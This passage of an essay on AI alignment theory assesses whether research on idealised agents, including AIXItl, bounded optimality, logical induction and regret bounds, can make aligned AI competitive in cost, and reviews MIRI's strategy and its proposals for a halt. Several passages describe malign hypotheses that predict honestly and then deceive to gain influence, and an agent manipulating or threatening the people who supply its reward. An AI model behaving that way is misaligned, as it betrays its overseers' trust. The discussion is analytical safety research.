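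Hutter found a way to avoid multiplying the running time by 2ˡ. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a single algorithm that competes with every program that provably solves a given problem within a provable time limit. If *t*(*x*) is a rival's time limit on input *x*, and *s*(*x*) is the time it takes to calculate that limit, Hutter's algorithm finishes within

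5 × *t*(*x*) + *d* × *s*(*x*) + *c*

where *d* and *c* depend on the rival but not on the input. The algorithm spends a tenth of its time going through proofs, looking for programs that solve the problem. It spends another tenth calculating their time limits for the input. The other eight tenths go on running whichever program has the lowest limit so far, starting again with twice as much time whenever a run doesn't finish. The restarts can waste up to three quarters of the running time, a factor of 4, and dividing by the eight-tenths share gives the factor of 5.

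Suppose there is a much faster way to multiply large matrices than any yet discovered. If the method can be proved correct and fast, Hutter's algorithm will eventually find it, and for large enough matrices will take only about five times as long as someone who knew the method from the start.

The difficulty is the constant *c*, because the algorithm may have to check every shorter proof before it finds the right one. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, Hutter's formula makes *c* more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. A computer that had performed a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶, so although the guarantee is correct, no one will ever run a task large enough to benefit from it.

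The overhead, as the requirement measures it, falls towards 400 per cent as tasks grow. This trend alone might wrongly suggest that the method is slow but usable. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous" and warns that the usual notation for running times, which ignores constant factors, can be severely misleading because it treats 10⁴² as equivalent to 1.

The theorem is also restricted to rivals with proofs because some problems have no fastest program; for every program that solves them, there is a faster one. And Hutter's algorithm needs an exact specification of the problem, so it doesn't help with "do what people intend", which is poorly specified at present.

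### The best program for a given machine

A chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long will lose every game. Russell and Subramanian used this example in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) to argue that AI needed a different theoretical goal, and they proposed "bounded optimality". An agent is bounded-optimal if its program's average score over the situations the designer expects is at least as high as that of any other program that could run on the same machine. The score includes the effects of thinking for too long.

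The simplest examples use procedures that take different amounts of time. Suppose one takes 5 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.5, while another takes 7 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.7. A deadline will arrive at a random moment in the next 10 seconds. The slower procedure finishes in time in 30 per cent of cases, so its average score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The faster one finishes in time in half of cases and averages 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it is the better choice even though its answers are worse.

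By definition, no rival on the same machine can beat a bounded-optimal agent, but finding one is usually very hard. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined *asymptotic* bounded optimality, which allows the agent a faster machine. A program *a* has this property if there is some number *k* such that, in all sufficiently complex environments,

*V*(*a*, *kM*) ≥ *V*(*b*, *M*) for every rival program *b*

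Here *M* is the machine, *kM* is the same machine made *k* times faster, and *V* is the program's worst score in environments of a given complexity. This formula is very close to the one for the competitiveness requirement, with *k* corresponding to 1 + δ and no loss of performance allowed. Russell and Subramanian also saw that the size of *k* matters, and said they would be happy with such a program "unless *k* were enormous".

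In one case they could be used to calculate how large *k* has to be. Suppose the designer doesn't know the deadline. The agent can run the best program for a 1-second deadline, then for 2 seconds, then 4, and so on. If the real deadline is *t*, the first program designed for at least that long takes less than 2*t*, and all the programs up to and including it take less than 4*t* in total. A machine four times as fast is therefore enough to match an agent built for the real deadline. That is an overhead of 300 per cent, which is small for a theorem but more than Christiano's forecasts imply developers would accept.

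The definition doesn't include the cost of finding the program. If one team spends $100 to find a program and another spends $100 million to find the same one, their agents are equally good by this definition. Russell and Subramanian studied how a designer could learn good procedures from examples. They showed that for some types of procedure, the number of examples needed grows only moderately with the complexity of the procedures and the accuracy required. But this learning happens outside the agent and doesn't affect its score. They thought applying bounded optimality to agents that learn was one of the most interesting open questions.

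### Reasoners that efficient rivals can't exploit

MIRI's researchers studied limited computation mathematically. A person may know how to calculate the 87,653rd digit of π but not have had time to do it, and so be uncertain what the digit is. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it requires anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be certain of the digit as well.

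*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it's false. If the price of a provable statement stayed at 90 cents forever, a trader could buy one share every day and make 10 cents on each. A "logical inductor" is a reasoner whose prices don't let any efficient trader make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader is efficient if a computer can work out its strategy in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

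This one condition has many useful consequences. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, a logical inductor learns to give each digit a probability of about 10 per cent. It also learns many patterns among mathematical statements long before it could prove the statements one by one.

The algorithm that achieves this is extremely slow. Each day, it combines a growing number of traders into one fund and searches by brute force for prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing. The allowed gain halves every day, so the total stays below $1. To test one set of prices, the algorithm checks every combination of true and false for the statements the fund trades, and 100 statements can have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. The algorithm therefore uses far more computation than the traders it has to withstand, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical".

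*Logical Induction* (2016) does not work out the running time of its algorithm, which depends on details such as the order in which the algorithm considers the traders. It also proves that no computable formula can give the time a logical inductor will take to become nearly certain of a provable statement. Such a formula could be used to decide whether any given statement has a proof, which is impossible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory doesn't provide useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task. The theory also puts no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited resources can achieve, so it can't be used to measure how close any system is to the best possible one.

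Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, came much closer to a statement about cost. Their agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward. Its rivals are "hypotheses", which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it receives.
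- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. In those tests, the hypothesis must fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent can choose between a sure reward of 0.6 and a bet that pays the value of some extremely distant binary digit of π. A hypothesis that recommends the sure reward and predicts 0.6 is always right, so the agent can't keep estimating that it will earn less than 0.6. It also can't keep overestimating its reward, so it has to earn at least 0.6 on average. If it can't predict the digits, the bet pays only about 0.5 on average, so it must learn to take the sure reward almost every time.

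To build such an agent, the researchers run an auction among the hypotheses. The hypothesis that promises the highest reward makes the decision, pays the amount it promised, and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money and can no longer win.

If every hypothesis takes time proportional to at most *g*(*t*) in round *t*, the agent can run in time proportional to *g*(*t*) × *q*(*t*). The factor *q*(*t*) has to grow without limit, but it can do so as slowly as the designer likes. For example, it could be 5 in round 4 billion and only 6 in round 18 billion billion. Such a factor is far smaller than 2ˡ, although the formula leaves out constant factors.

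The researchers also proved that the agent can't run in time proportional to *g*(*t*) alone. If it could, one of the hypotheses could calculate the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise the highest possible reward. The agent would never follow the recommendation and so could never test it.

This result doesn't rule out a low-overhead aligned version of any particular training procedure, even though it involves an overhead that has to keep growing and Christiano hoped for one that shrinks. The impossibility proof depends on Oesterheld and colleagues wanting one agent that matches every hypothesis in the class. The competitiveness requirement is easier to meet in this respect, because it allows a different aligned version for each benchmark.

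A more serious limitation is that the guarantee applies only in the long run, so an agent that wasted its first trillion decisions could still satisfy both conditions. Oesterheld and colleagues say that there can be no theory of how best to use, for example, 10 hours on a particular computer to solve any given problem. Yet developers with a fixed budget would want to know something very similar.

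### Counting what an agent loses while it learns

A regret bound can show how much experience an agent needs to do nearly as well as the best rival in the class. Regret is the total reward that the best rival would have earned, minus what the agent earned. Suppose that rewards are between 0 and 1 and a theorem limits regret after *T* rounds to 10√*T*. After 100 rounds the limit is 100, or 1 per round, which guarantees nothing. After a million rounds it is 10,000, or 0.01 per round, so the agent has done nearly as well as the best rival.

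Regret bounds are central to the work of Vanessa Kosoy, who aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her overview of the programme, starts from AIXI and lists its neglect of computational limits as the first problem. She notes that restricting AIXI to programs that run quickly usually produces an agent that is computable but still far too slow. Efficient methods exist for environments with few possible states, but realistic environments have far too many. A world of 100 objects, each with 10 possible states, already has 10¹⁰⁰ states.

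Kosoy wants to find what she calls a "frugal universal prior", a way of assigning probabilities to hypotheses before seeing any data. It should favour simple hypotheses but be rich enough to describe the real world, and an agent using it should be able to learn and plan in polynomial time with a good regret bound. Such a result would limit the computation the agent uses as well as the reward it loses while learning. It might still not satisfy a developer, because polynomial time allows large overheads. If a rival needs *n*² steps and the agent needs *n*³, the agent is 1,000 times slower when *n* is 1,000.

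She applies the same standard to logical induction. Its guarantees have no useful rates of convergence, and it learns from a fixed sequence of theorems instead of choosing the most informative calculations. She expects this to be "astronomically inefficient".

Irreversible mistakes, which Kosoy calls traps, make regret bounds much harder to prove. Suppose an agent could be in either of two worlds. In the first, action A leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and action B to a reward of 0. In the second, the results are reversed. Over *T* rounds, an agent that chooses A with probability *p* has an expected regret of about (1 − *p*)*T* in the first world and *pT* in the second. One of these is always at least *T*/2, so no agent can guarantee that its average regret will shrink as *T* grows. Most theorems avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. This is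 a poor assumption for alignment research, since the risk that concerns Christiano in *AI alignment topics* is that AI will have irreversible unintended effects on the course of society.

Even without traps, an agent may need far more experience than the amount of information it has to learn would suggest. An agent that can find a 40-bit password only by guessing, for example, needs about 550 billion attempts on average to learn those 40 bits.

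It isn't always clear what the rivals would have earned, either. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer with a safe option that pays 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes the safe option seems to have missed a reward of 1, but the gamble would have paid 0 if the agent had taken it. The usual measure therefore assigns a regret of 0.5 per round to an agent that always makes the best available choice. Their theory avoids this by judging a hypothesis only by what happens when the agent follows it.

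Kosoy's programme comes closest to the competitiveness requirement in a remark about deep learning. She finds it plausible that existing algorithms, such as those that train transformers, already learn according to a frugal universal prior. If she is right, her theory would eventually describe the unaligned benchmark, and researchers might be able to prove how much less competitive an aligned variant is. She doesn't prioritise this work, partly because many academics already study deep learning and partly because a breakthrough could speed up the development of more capable AI.

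### Training procedures and alignment

Ideal-agent theory can clearly express the idea of doing as well as every rival in a class with limited extra resources. The definition of asymptotic bounded optimality does so in one line. The rivals in these theorems are mostly finished agents, whereas the requirement compares training procedures. Since a training procedure is also a program, a fairly natural fix is for a theorem to treat training and use as one long run. An agent that spent too long in training would then get a lower score. The agents of Oesterheld and colleagues already learn while they act, and ARC's "train and explain" conjecture shows that a formal limit can apply directly to training time.

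Combining training and use would still hide increases in the cost and length of training, which developers care about. Suppose that training a system costs $100 million and running it over its lifetime costs $900 million. An aligned procedure that doubles both the cost and length of training raises the total cost by only 10 per cent. Under a theorem about the whole run, this would be a modest overhead, but a developer in a close race might lose because training took twice as long. The theorem would need a separate limit for each stage, much as Hubinger separates training competitiveness from performance competitiveness.

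Alignment is much harder to add. All the decision-making theories measure success by a reward or score that somebody has already chosen. If that score captured everything people care about, the best agent would be aligned by definition, but nobody knows how to write such a score. When people provide the reward instead, a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase it by manipulating or threatening them, as Hutter warned.

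Some of these agents match their rivals by following them, which adds to the danger. AIXI*tl* follows whichever program gives the highest estimate, and the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues works in a similar way. If the best performer is a program with harmful aims of its own, the agent will do what that program recommends. This is one reason Christiano lists "benign induction" as a research topic. He asks for a method that learns reasonably quickly but avoids the "pathological" hypotheses that affect both logical induction and Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which AIXI is based. A response to Kosoy's programme, *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, similarly argues that researchers would have to rule out strange failures directly before they could hope to prove a regret bound. If so, they would have to solve much of the alignment problem before proving the bound,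 so they couldn't rely on the bound to solve it.

Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, by contrast, makes alignment part of the mathematics. It models a group of agents, including people, who must reach approximate agreement on a number of objectives, and it measures how much they have to communicate to do so. Nayebi proves that once there are enough agents or objectives, no amount of computing power or rationality can remove this communication overhead. The theorem shows that a formal theory can include an overhead for alignment. But it doesn't compare that overhead with the resources an unaligned benchmark would need, so it can't show whether alignment would add 1 per cent or 1,000 per cent.

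Neither ideal-agent theory nor the formula for the competitiveness requirement defines alignment, so it would be unfair to fault only the theory for this. As the table shows, the theories differ greatly in how close they come to stating the cost and performance parts of the requirement.

| Theory | Rivals the agent has to match | Cost of running the agent | Is the cost of producing the agent included? |
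|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness requirement, for comparison | Each benchmark training procedure, with its own aligned version | Little more than the benchmark's | Yes |
| AIXI | All agents, on average over computable environments | Unlimited | No |
| AIXI*tl* | Short, fast programs that provably never overestimate their reward | About 2ˡ times a rival's | Yes, as a vast search for proofs |
| Hutter's fastest algorithm | Provably correct programs with provable time limits | About 5 times a rival's on very large tasks, plus a vast constant | Yes, as part of the constant |
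| Asymptotic bounded optimality | All programs that run on the same machine | *k* times a rival's | No |
| Logical induction | All polynomial-time traders | Not specified, but far more than a trader's | Learning happens during use, with no computable limit on how long it takes |
| Bounded inductive rationality | All hypotheses within a time limit | A rival's, times a factor that grows very slowly | Learning happens during use, with no limit on how long it takes |
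| Regret bounds | The best rival in a chosen class | Depends on the method; Kosoy aims for polynomial time | Partly, as reward lost while learning |

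## Whether research on ideal agents can meet the requirement

Nobody expects a developer to run AIXI or a logical inductor. Researchers who study ideal agents hope the theory will lead to something practical, either a better design for AI or concepts that make another method work. MIRI has pursued both. It also came to believe that aligned AI would take much longer to build than unaligned AI, and it now campaigns for governments to stop the AI race.

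### A principled AI that outperforms its rivals

Taylor's account of the MIRI view gives a reason to think that a principled system could be more capable as well as safer. If mainstream researchers learn little about reasoning from the networks they train, a small group that studies reasoning directly might find better algorithms that others have missed.

Wei Dai, commenting on Taylor's post, thought that MIRI wanted to beat unaligned AI, while Christiano wanted only to match it. MIRI's aim was to prevent an unaligned system from rapidly improving itself. Dai added that Soares, for one, may have set this goal because he was pessimistic about what would happen if aligned AI only matched unaligned AI, rather than because he thought winning would be easy.

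Christiano's objection that safety researchers are too few to out-invent the rest of the field applies directly to this aim. A separate design would also have to stay ahead as everyone else's work improved.

In 2017, MIRI began trying something close to this plan. It looked for new foundations for optimisation to replace gradient descent, designed from the start so that people could understand and align the result. In its *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI hoped that these foundations would apply as broadly as gradient descent does. But it was not trying to beat machine learning on computational efficiency or speed of development, and it didn't expect the new algorithms to tell cat pictures from other pictures any time soon, so a developer who had to compete on cost could not have used them.

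In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares said the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether the fault lay in their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. Part of the problem was that they were making slow progress and thought human-level AI might not be far off. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year on all its activities, including moving staff during the pandemic.

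A few years of work by one small group is weak evidence that nobody can build a principled AI. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano says that a few failed attempts at a problem are little evidence that it can't be solved, because many such problems are solved after ten years of effort. The outcome is better evidence for his point about the number of researchers, since MIRI's ran short of time while a much larger field kept improving gradient descent.

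The success of deep learning also weakens the case that a principled design would be more capable. MIRI itself argued that people don't need clear concepts of intelligence to build human-level AI, because evolution produced human brains without any model of what it was doing. If that is true, a team that understands intelligence has no obvious head start over a team that trains larger networks. This doesn't affect MIRI's safety argument, which is that a powerful search can produce a mind with aims quite different from the ones it was selected for. For example, evolution selected people for having descendants, and they invented birth control.

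### Removing confusion first

Ideal-agent theory could still help if it gave other researchers the concepts they need. MIRI calls this work "deconfusion", which Soares describes as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". At ten, he was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. He was no longer confused by 20, because he could learn the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. Similarly, Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in a few lines that any physicist could use.

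Soares argues that very powerful AI will need precise direction, and that current ideas of "optimisation" and "aiming" are too vague to provide it. One of his examples is the difference between a program that plays Go and a system that reasons about the real world. The Go program seems safe partly because it considers only a board, however much computing power it has. But it's hard to say what "reasoning about the real world" means. A hunter-gatherer who believes the forest is full of spirits is doing it, despite being wrong about almost everything in physics, and a chess program isn't. Without a definition of the difference, it's hard for researchers to say when the danger begins.

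Better understanding could also reduce the resources that safety requires. Yudkowsky (2017) observes in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* that people can build things they don't fully understand, but usually have to make them far stronger than necessary. Some Roman bridges have stood for two thousand years, probably longer than their builders needed. If nobody knows which part of an AI system will fail, a careful team has to protect every part. Suppose a system has 100 parts that require equal resources, and protecting a part doubles the resources it requires. Protecting all of them adds an overhead of 100 per cent. If only five parts were dangerous, a theory that reliably identified them would reduce the overhead to 5 per cent, even if the theory itself never ran on a computer.

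I think this is the best reason for someone who accepts the competitiveness requirement to support foundational research. So far it is only a possibility, because nobody has used ideal-agent theory to remove an expensive safeguard from a real system.

Christiano also thinks that confidence in any alignment method will require a better understanding of how people and machines deliberate. He prefers a more "surgical" approach than most of MIRI's researchers, finding out exactly what a particular method needs instead of seeking a broad account of good reasoning. ARC's researchers, for example, have no formal definition of "mechanistic" or of what it means for a network to know something, and this is the kind of confusion that concerns MIRI. But ARC reached these questions while trying to meet a limit on computation, so it has a fairly good idea of what a useful definition would have to do.

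### Distilling a slow algorithm into a fast one

Taylor suggested a way to combine the two traditions. Theorists would first find an algorithm that reasons well and safely, even if it was far too slow to use. Something like Christiano's amplification scheme could then "distil" it into an efficient neural network. She said her picture of this was vague, but thought the two approaches might support each other.

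The problem she had in mind concerns questions whose answers nobody can score. If people can score an answer with less than about two weeks' work, they can train a system on those scores. Many important questions aren't like that, yet people answer some of them. Scientists make predictions about distant galaxies using rules of reasoning that worked closer to home. A developer could search by brute force for a program that does well on small, checkable tasks, and hope that it has learned rules of this kind. But the search might find a program that reasons very well and has aims of its own.

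Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI, gives the clearest example. Some of the short programs it considers might describe a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings could figure out that someone is using their program to make predictions, predict correctly for as long as it suits them, and then give a false prediction to gain influence. Researchers call such programs malign hypotheses.

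Suppose the shortest honest program that fits all the data so far has 1,000 bits, and a malign program that also fits has 990. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the malign program gets 1,024 times as much weight as the honest one. When the two first disagree, the malign program's prediction gets about 99.9 per cent of their combined weight. If that prediction is wrong, the method discards the program, but one false prediction about something irreversible could be enough to cause lasting harm.

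Nobody can run Solomonoff induction to see whether this happens, and the lengths here are invented. Taylor still thought the problem was particularly important. Christiano mostly agreed and favoured foundational work on it, though he would have approached it differently from MIRI.

The competitiveness requirement makes it harder to exclude malign hypotheses. A developer could exclude them by allowing only very simple programs, none of which could contain an intelligent being. But those programs might also be unable to learn the rules of reasoning that make a brute-force rival capable. An aligned system has to gain those rules in some other way.

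Whether distillation is practical depends on how slow the original algorithm is. Suppose a network answers a billion questions during training, using one unit of compute for each, and the careful algorithm uses 10,000 units per answer. Running the algorithm on one question in 100,000 means 10,000 runs, or 100 million units, an overhead of 10 per cent. If the algorithm takes 2¹⁰⁰ units, as a brute-force search might, a single run uses about 10²¹ times as much compute as the whole training. No developer could produce even one example for the network to learn from. Theorists would therefore need to find an algorithm that is slow but still feasible to run, or one that a series of faster approximations can reach step by step. Even then, the network might learn to agree with the algorithm only on the kinds of question used in training.

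Taylor raised a further difficulty in *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano's research agenda*, written when she was not working at MIRI. She argued that ALBA, an early form of Christiano's amplification scheme, could match only abilities that a rival had gained through learning, and could not produce an equivalent of a system that was powerful because its designers understood reasoning and had programmed it accordingly. This argument seems to weaken her earlier suggestion, which relied on "something like ALBA" to distil an algorithm that people had designed by understanding reasoning.

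Christiano replied that learning was already the main component of powerful AI and posed harder safety problems than the other techniques. When he tried to analyse the alternatives, such as a copy of evolution, he also got stuck on learning. The systems built since then support his choice to start with learning, but they are weaker evidence that his scheme would work. Taylor complained that the scheme rested on "plausibility arguments" that researchers could neither prove nor easily act on.

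### Accepting that alignment takes longer

Yudkowsky didn't expect any of this work to make aligned AI as quick to build as unaligned AI. His 2017 essay compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, one that cuts every corner and another that hurries where it can but takes enough care to have more than a 25 per cent chance of success. He estimates that the careful project will normally take at least 50 per cent or two years longer, whichever is less.

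The careful project takes at least 18 months if the careless one takes 12, and at least eight years if the careless one takes six. Under Hubinger's test of training competitiveness, a team could accept this delay on a 12-month project only if it was more than six months ahead. Even then, the definition allows the careful project to fail almost three times in four.

He expects the delay to come from many ordinary sources. The team might have to build a second AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first. It might refuse to rent computers from a cloud company, to avoid trusting outsiders with the code. People would have to approve the system's major actions, which would limit its speed. When something strange happened, the team would stop and find out why, while its rival tried different patches until the program seemed to run again.

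Yudkowsky also compares alignment with other work where failure has serious consequences. NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects at about 100 times the usual cost per line. He suggests that surgeons would work much faster if they were operating on large plants and it was acceptable to kill a tenth of the plants. These comparisons make a substantial delay plausible, but they don't establish its size. They range from 1.5 times to 100 times, and he chose cases where he already thought that safety added a lot of time or money.

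His estimate also concerns time, which can differ greatly from cost. ARC's explaining algorithm could double the computation used in training but add little delay if it ran in parallel. Human approval might cost little but still delay the whole project. Customers want reliable products, so any serious commercial project today would include some of the work he lists. Only the rest counts as an alignment tax.

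Christiano was more hopeful about the engineering. He told AI Impacts that there was at least a one-in-three chance of solving the problem so completely on paper that no additional engineering effort would be needed. He thought MIRI would put the chance close to zero. As he understood MIRI's position, doing something right is generally much harder than just doing it, and every extra step is another chance for a large, chaotic organisation to make a mistake.

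*Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* includes the argument that, because alignment adds significant development time, humanity needs a very safety-conscious group with far more resources than its rivals, so that it can hope to reach human-level AI more than a year before them. The group would also have to keep its discoveries secret, or it would lose its technical lead as soon as it gained one.

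Such a group wouldn't have to stay competitive indefinitely. A reply to Dai under Taylor's post describes the strategy as building the least powerful AI that could stabilise the world, then using the time gained to decide what to do next. MIRI's researchers have given the example of an AI told to copy a strawberry without causing serious harm elsewhere. Christiano found it "a little weird" even to define competitiveness for an AI with one job like this. He thought MIRI was more willing to settle for such a system because it was more pessimistic about the general problem.

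The plan relies on a large lead instead of a low overhead, and that lead may not exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. One American company's lead over another is presumably shorter.

### Halting development

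MIRI no longer relies on any company having such a lead. MIRI (2024) reports that it began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards public awareness and governance in 2023. Scher and colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team that MIRI set up as part of this change.

In May 2025, the team published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. It rejects a light-touch policy, an American national project and a balance of power based on threats of sabotage, because all three seem to carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. It recommends an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, followed by a halt. The halt would last until researchers had justified confidence that they could continue without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. The team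 was speaking for itself, not for all of MIRI.

Scher and colleagues followed in November 2025 with a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts how much computation anyone may use to train an AI.

| Arithmetic operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring required |
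| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a new training run of that size would be four times the limit. The coalition would track AI chips and inspect the buildings that house them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could still use existing models.

The researchers admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, and that it could create openings for authoritarian rule. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. They still prefer it to the alternatives because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable.

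MIRI has continued to argue for a halt this year. In May, MIRI (2026) repeated that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (MIRI, 2026) mentions an article in The Hill that urged the American government to lead in coordinating a global halt. In October, MIRI updated a memo that collects Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation on AI. A halt goes much further than the slower pace that Amodei and other company leaders support.

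A halt would suspend the competitive pressure behind the requirement, and researchers could spend 20 years on a theory that would otherwise be finished too late. MIRI is pessimistic about alignment research partly because of deadlines, and a halt is its only proposal that would remove them.

The cost of alignment would matter again once the halt ended. If researchers had by then found an aligned procedure that cost 10 per cent more than an unaligned one, governments could probably relax most of the controls. If it cost ten times as much, anyone who escaped inspection could still build an unaligned system for a tenth of the price. The controls would then have to continue, unless the aligned systems could stop people from building unaligned ones. Lowering the cost of alignment would therefore be valuable even to people who want a halt, because it would shorten the time the agreement had to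 hold.

The draft agreement could also restrict some of the research that MIRI once hoped would solve the problem. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation, so Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. They would start with machine learning and might extend the ban to other kinds of AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The extended ban would cover a principled design that could outperform deep learning. Purely conceptual work would probably be allowed, but theorists might find it hard to test their ideas on powerful systems.

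### Judging a theory by the cost of a procedure

Defenders of ideal-agent theory can answer that the requirement applies the wrong standard, because a theory isn't a training procedure. According to MIRI's 2018 account, the research was meant to help future developers see the problem clearly, not to tell anyone directly how to build an aligned system. Yudkowsky compares the situation to that of people who want to land on the Moon but haven't discovered calculus or Newton's laws of motion. They shouldn't reject calculus just because it doesn't tell them how to build a rocket.

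Garrabrant and colleagues wanted to know what good reasoning about mathematics would look like, and they made real progress on that question with an algorithm that nobody will ever use. This is a good answer to the complaint that logical inductors are impossibly slow. Logical induction at least suggests why it is sensible to say that an unproved mathematical statement is "probably" true.

But the answer only postpones the question of cost. MIRI also hoped to pass its understanding on to the developers who would need it, before anyone built and deployed human-level AI, and those developers would have budgets and rivals. If the theory showed them only how to build aligned systems at 100 times the usual cost, they would need a global agreement before they could use it. A fair test of a theory is whether it makes some procedure safer at the same cost, or lowers the cost without reducing safety,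 early enough to be useful.

Agent foundations, as this field is called, has little to show by that test so far. Taylor wrote that Christiano's agenda "goes for the throat" and produces an actual strategy, while agent foundations produces a list of research questions. But she didn't conclude that everyone should follow him, because attacking the whole problem at once tends to lead to questions nobody can answer.

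Christiano has questioned whether deconfusion has to come first. When he described methods he found promising, such as training a system on inputs chosen to make it fail, MIRI's researchers replied that these didn't address the essence of the problem. He asked how they knew what the essence was. He thought few serious candidate solutions had been tried and failed, so there was little evidence of a deep difficulty that all of them shared. He accepted that the difficulty might exist, but wanted stronger evidence before abandoning an approach because of it.

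The field's current defenders openly admit its lack of results. *Deconfusion*, a page from a wiki on agent foundations, says that researchers have strong intuitions that certain mathematical objects should be definable and have provable properties, but haven't succeeded yet because they are still very confused about how to think about the subject. It says they still expect that robust practical solutions will first need a deeper understanding of it. That may be right, but the lack of results isn't evidence for it, and the field's members would be more persuasive if they said what they expect to achieve by a given date.

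MIRI's agent foundations team left the institute in 2024. A supporter commenting on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) at first thought this was a very bad decision, but then concluded that the researchers would be better off raising their own money than working for an organisation that wasn't hopeful about their work. The supporter wanted the research to be ready for a period when AI systems could do much of it.

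That plan looks more realistic now that AI systems can prove difficult theorems, and it might let a small field make up for its lack of people. But the hardest part would remain, because the defenders themselves say the field is held back mainly by not knowing which definitions to use, and someone must still choose the right theorems to prove. An AI could also propose definitions, but people would then have to judge whether a proposed definition of "aligned" captured what they meant, while relying on a system whose alignment they had not yet established.
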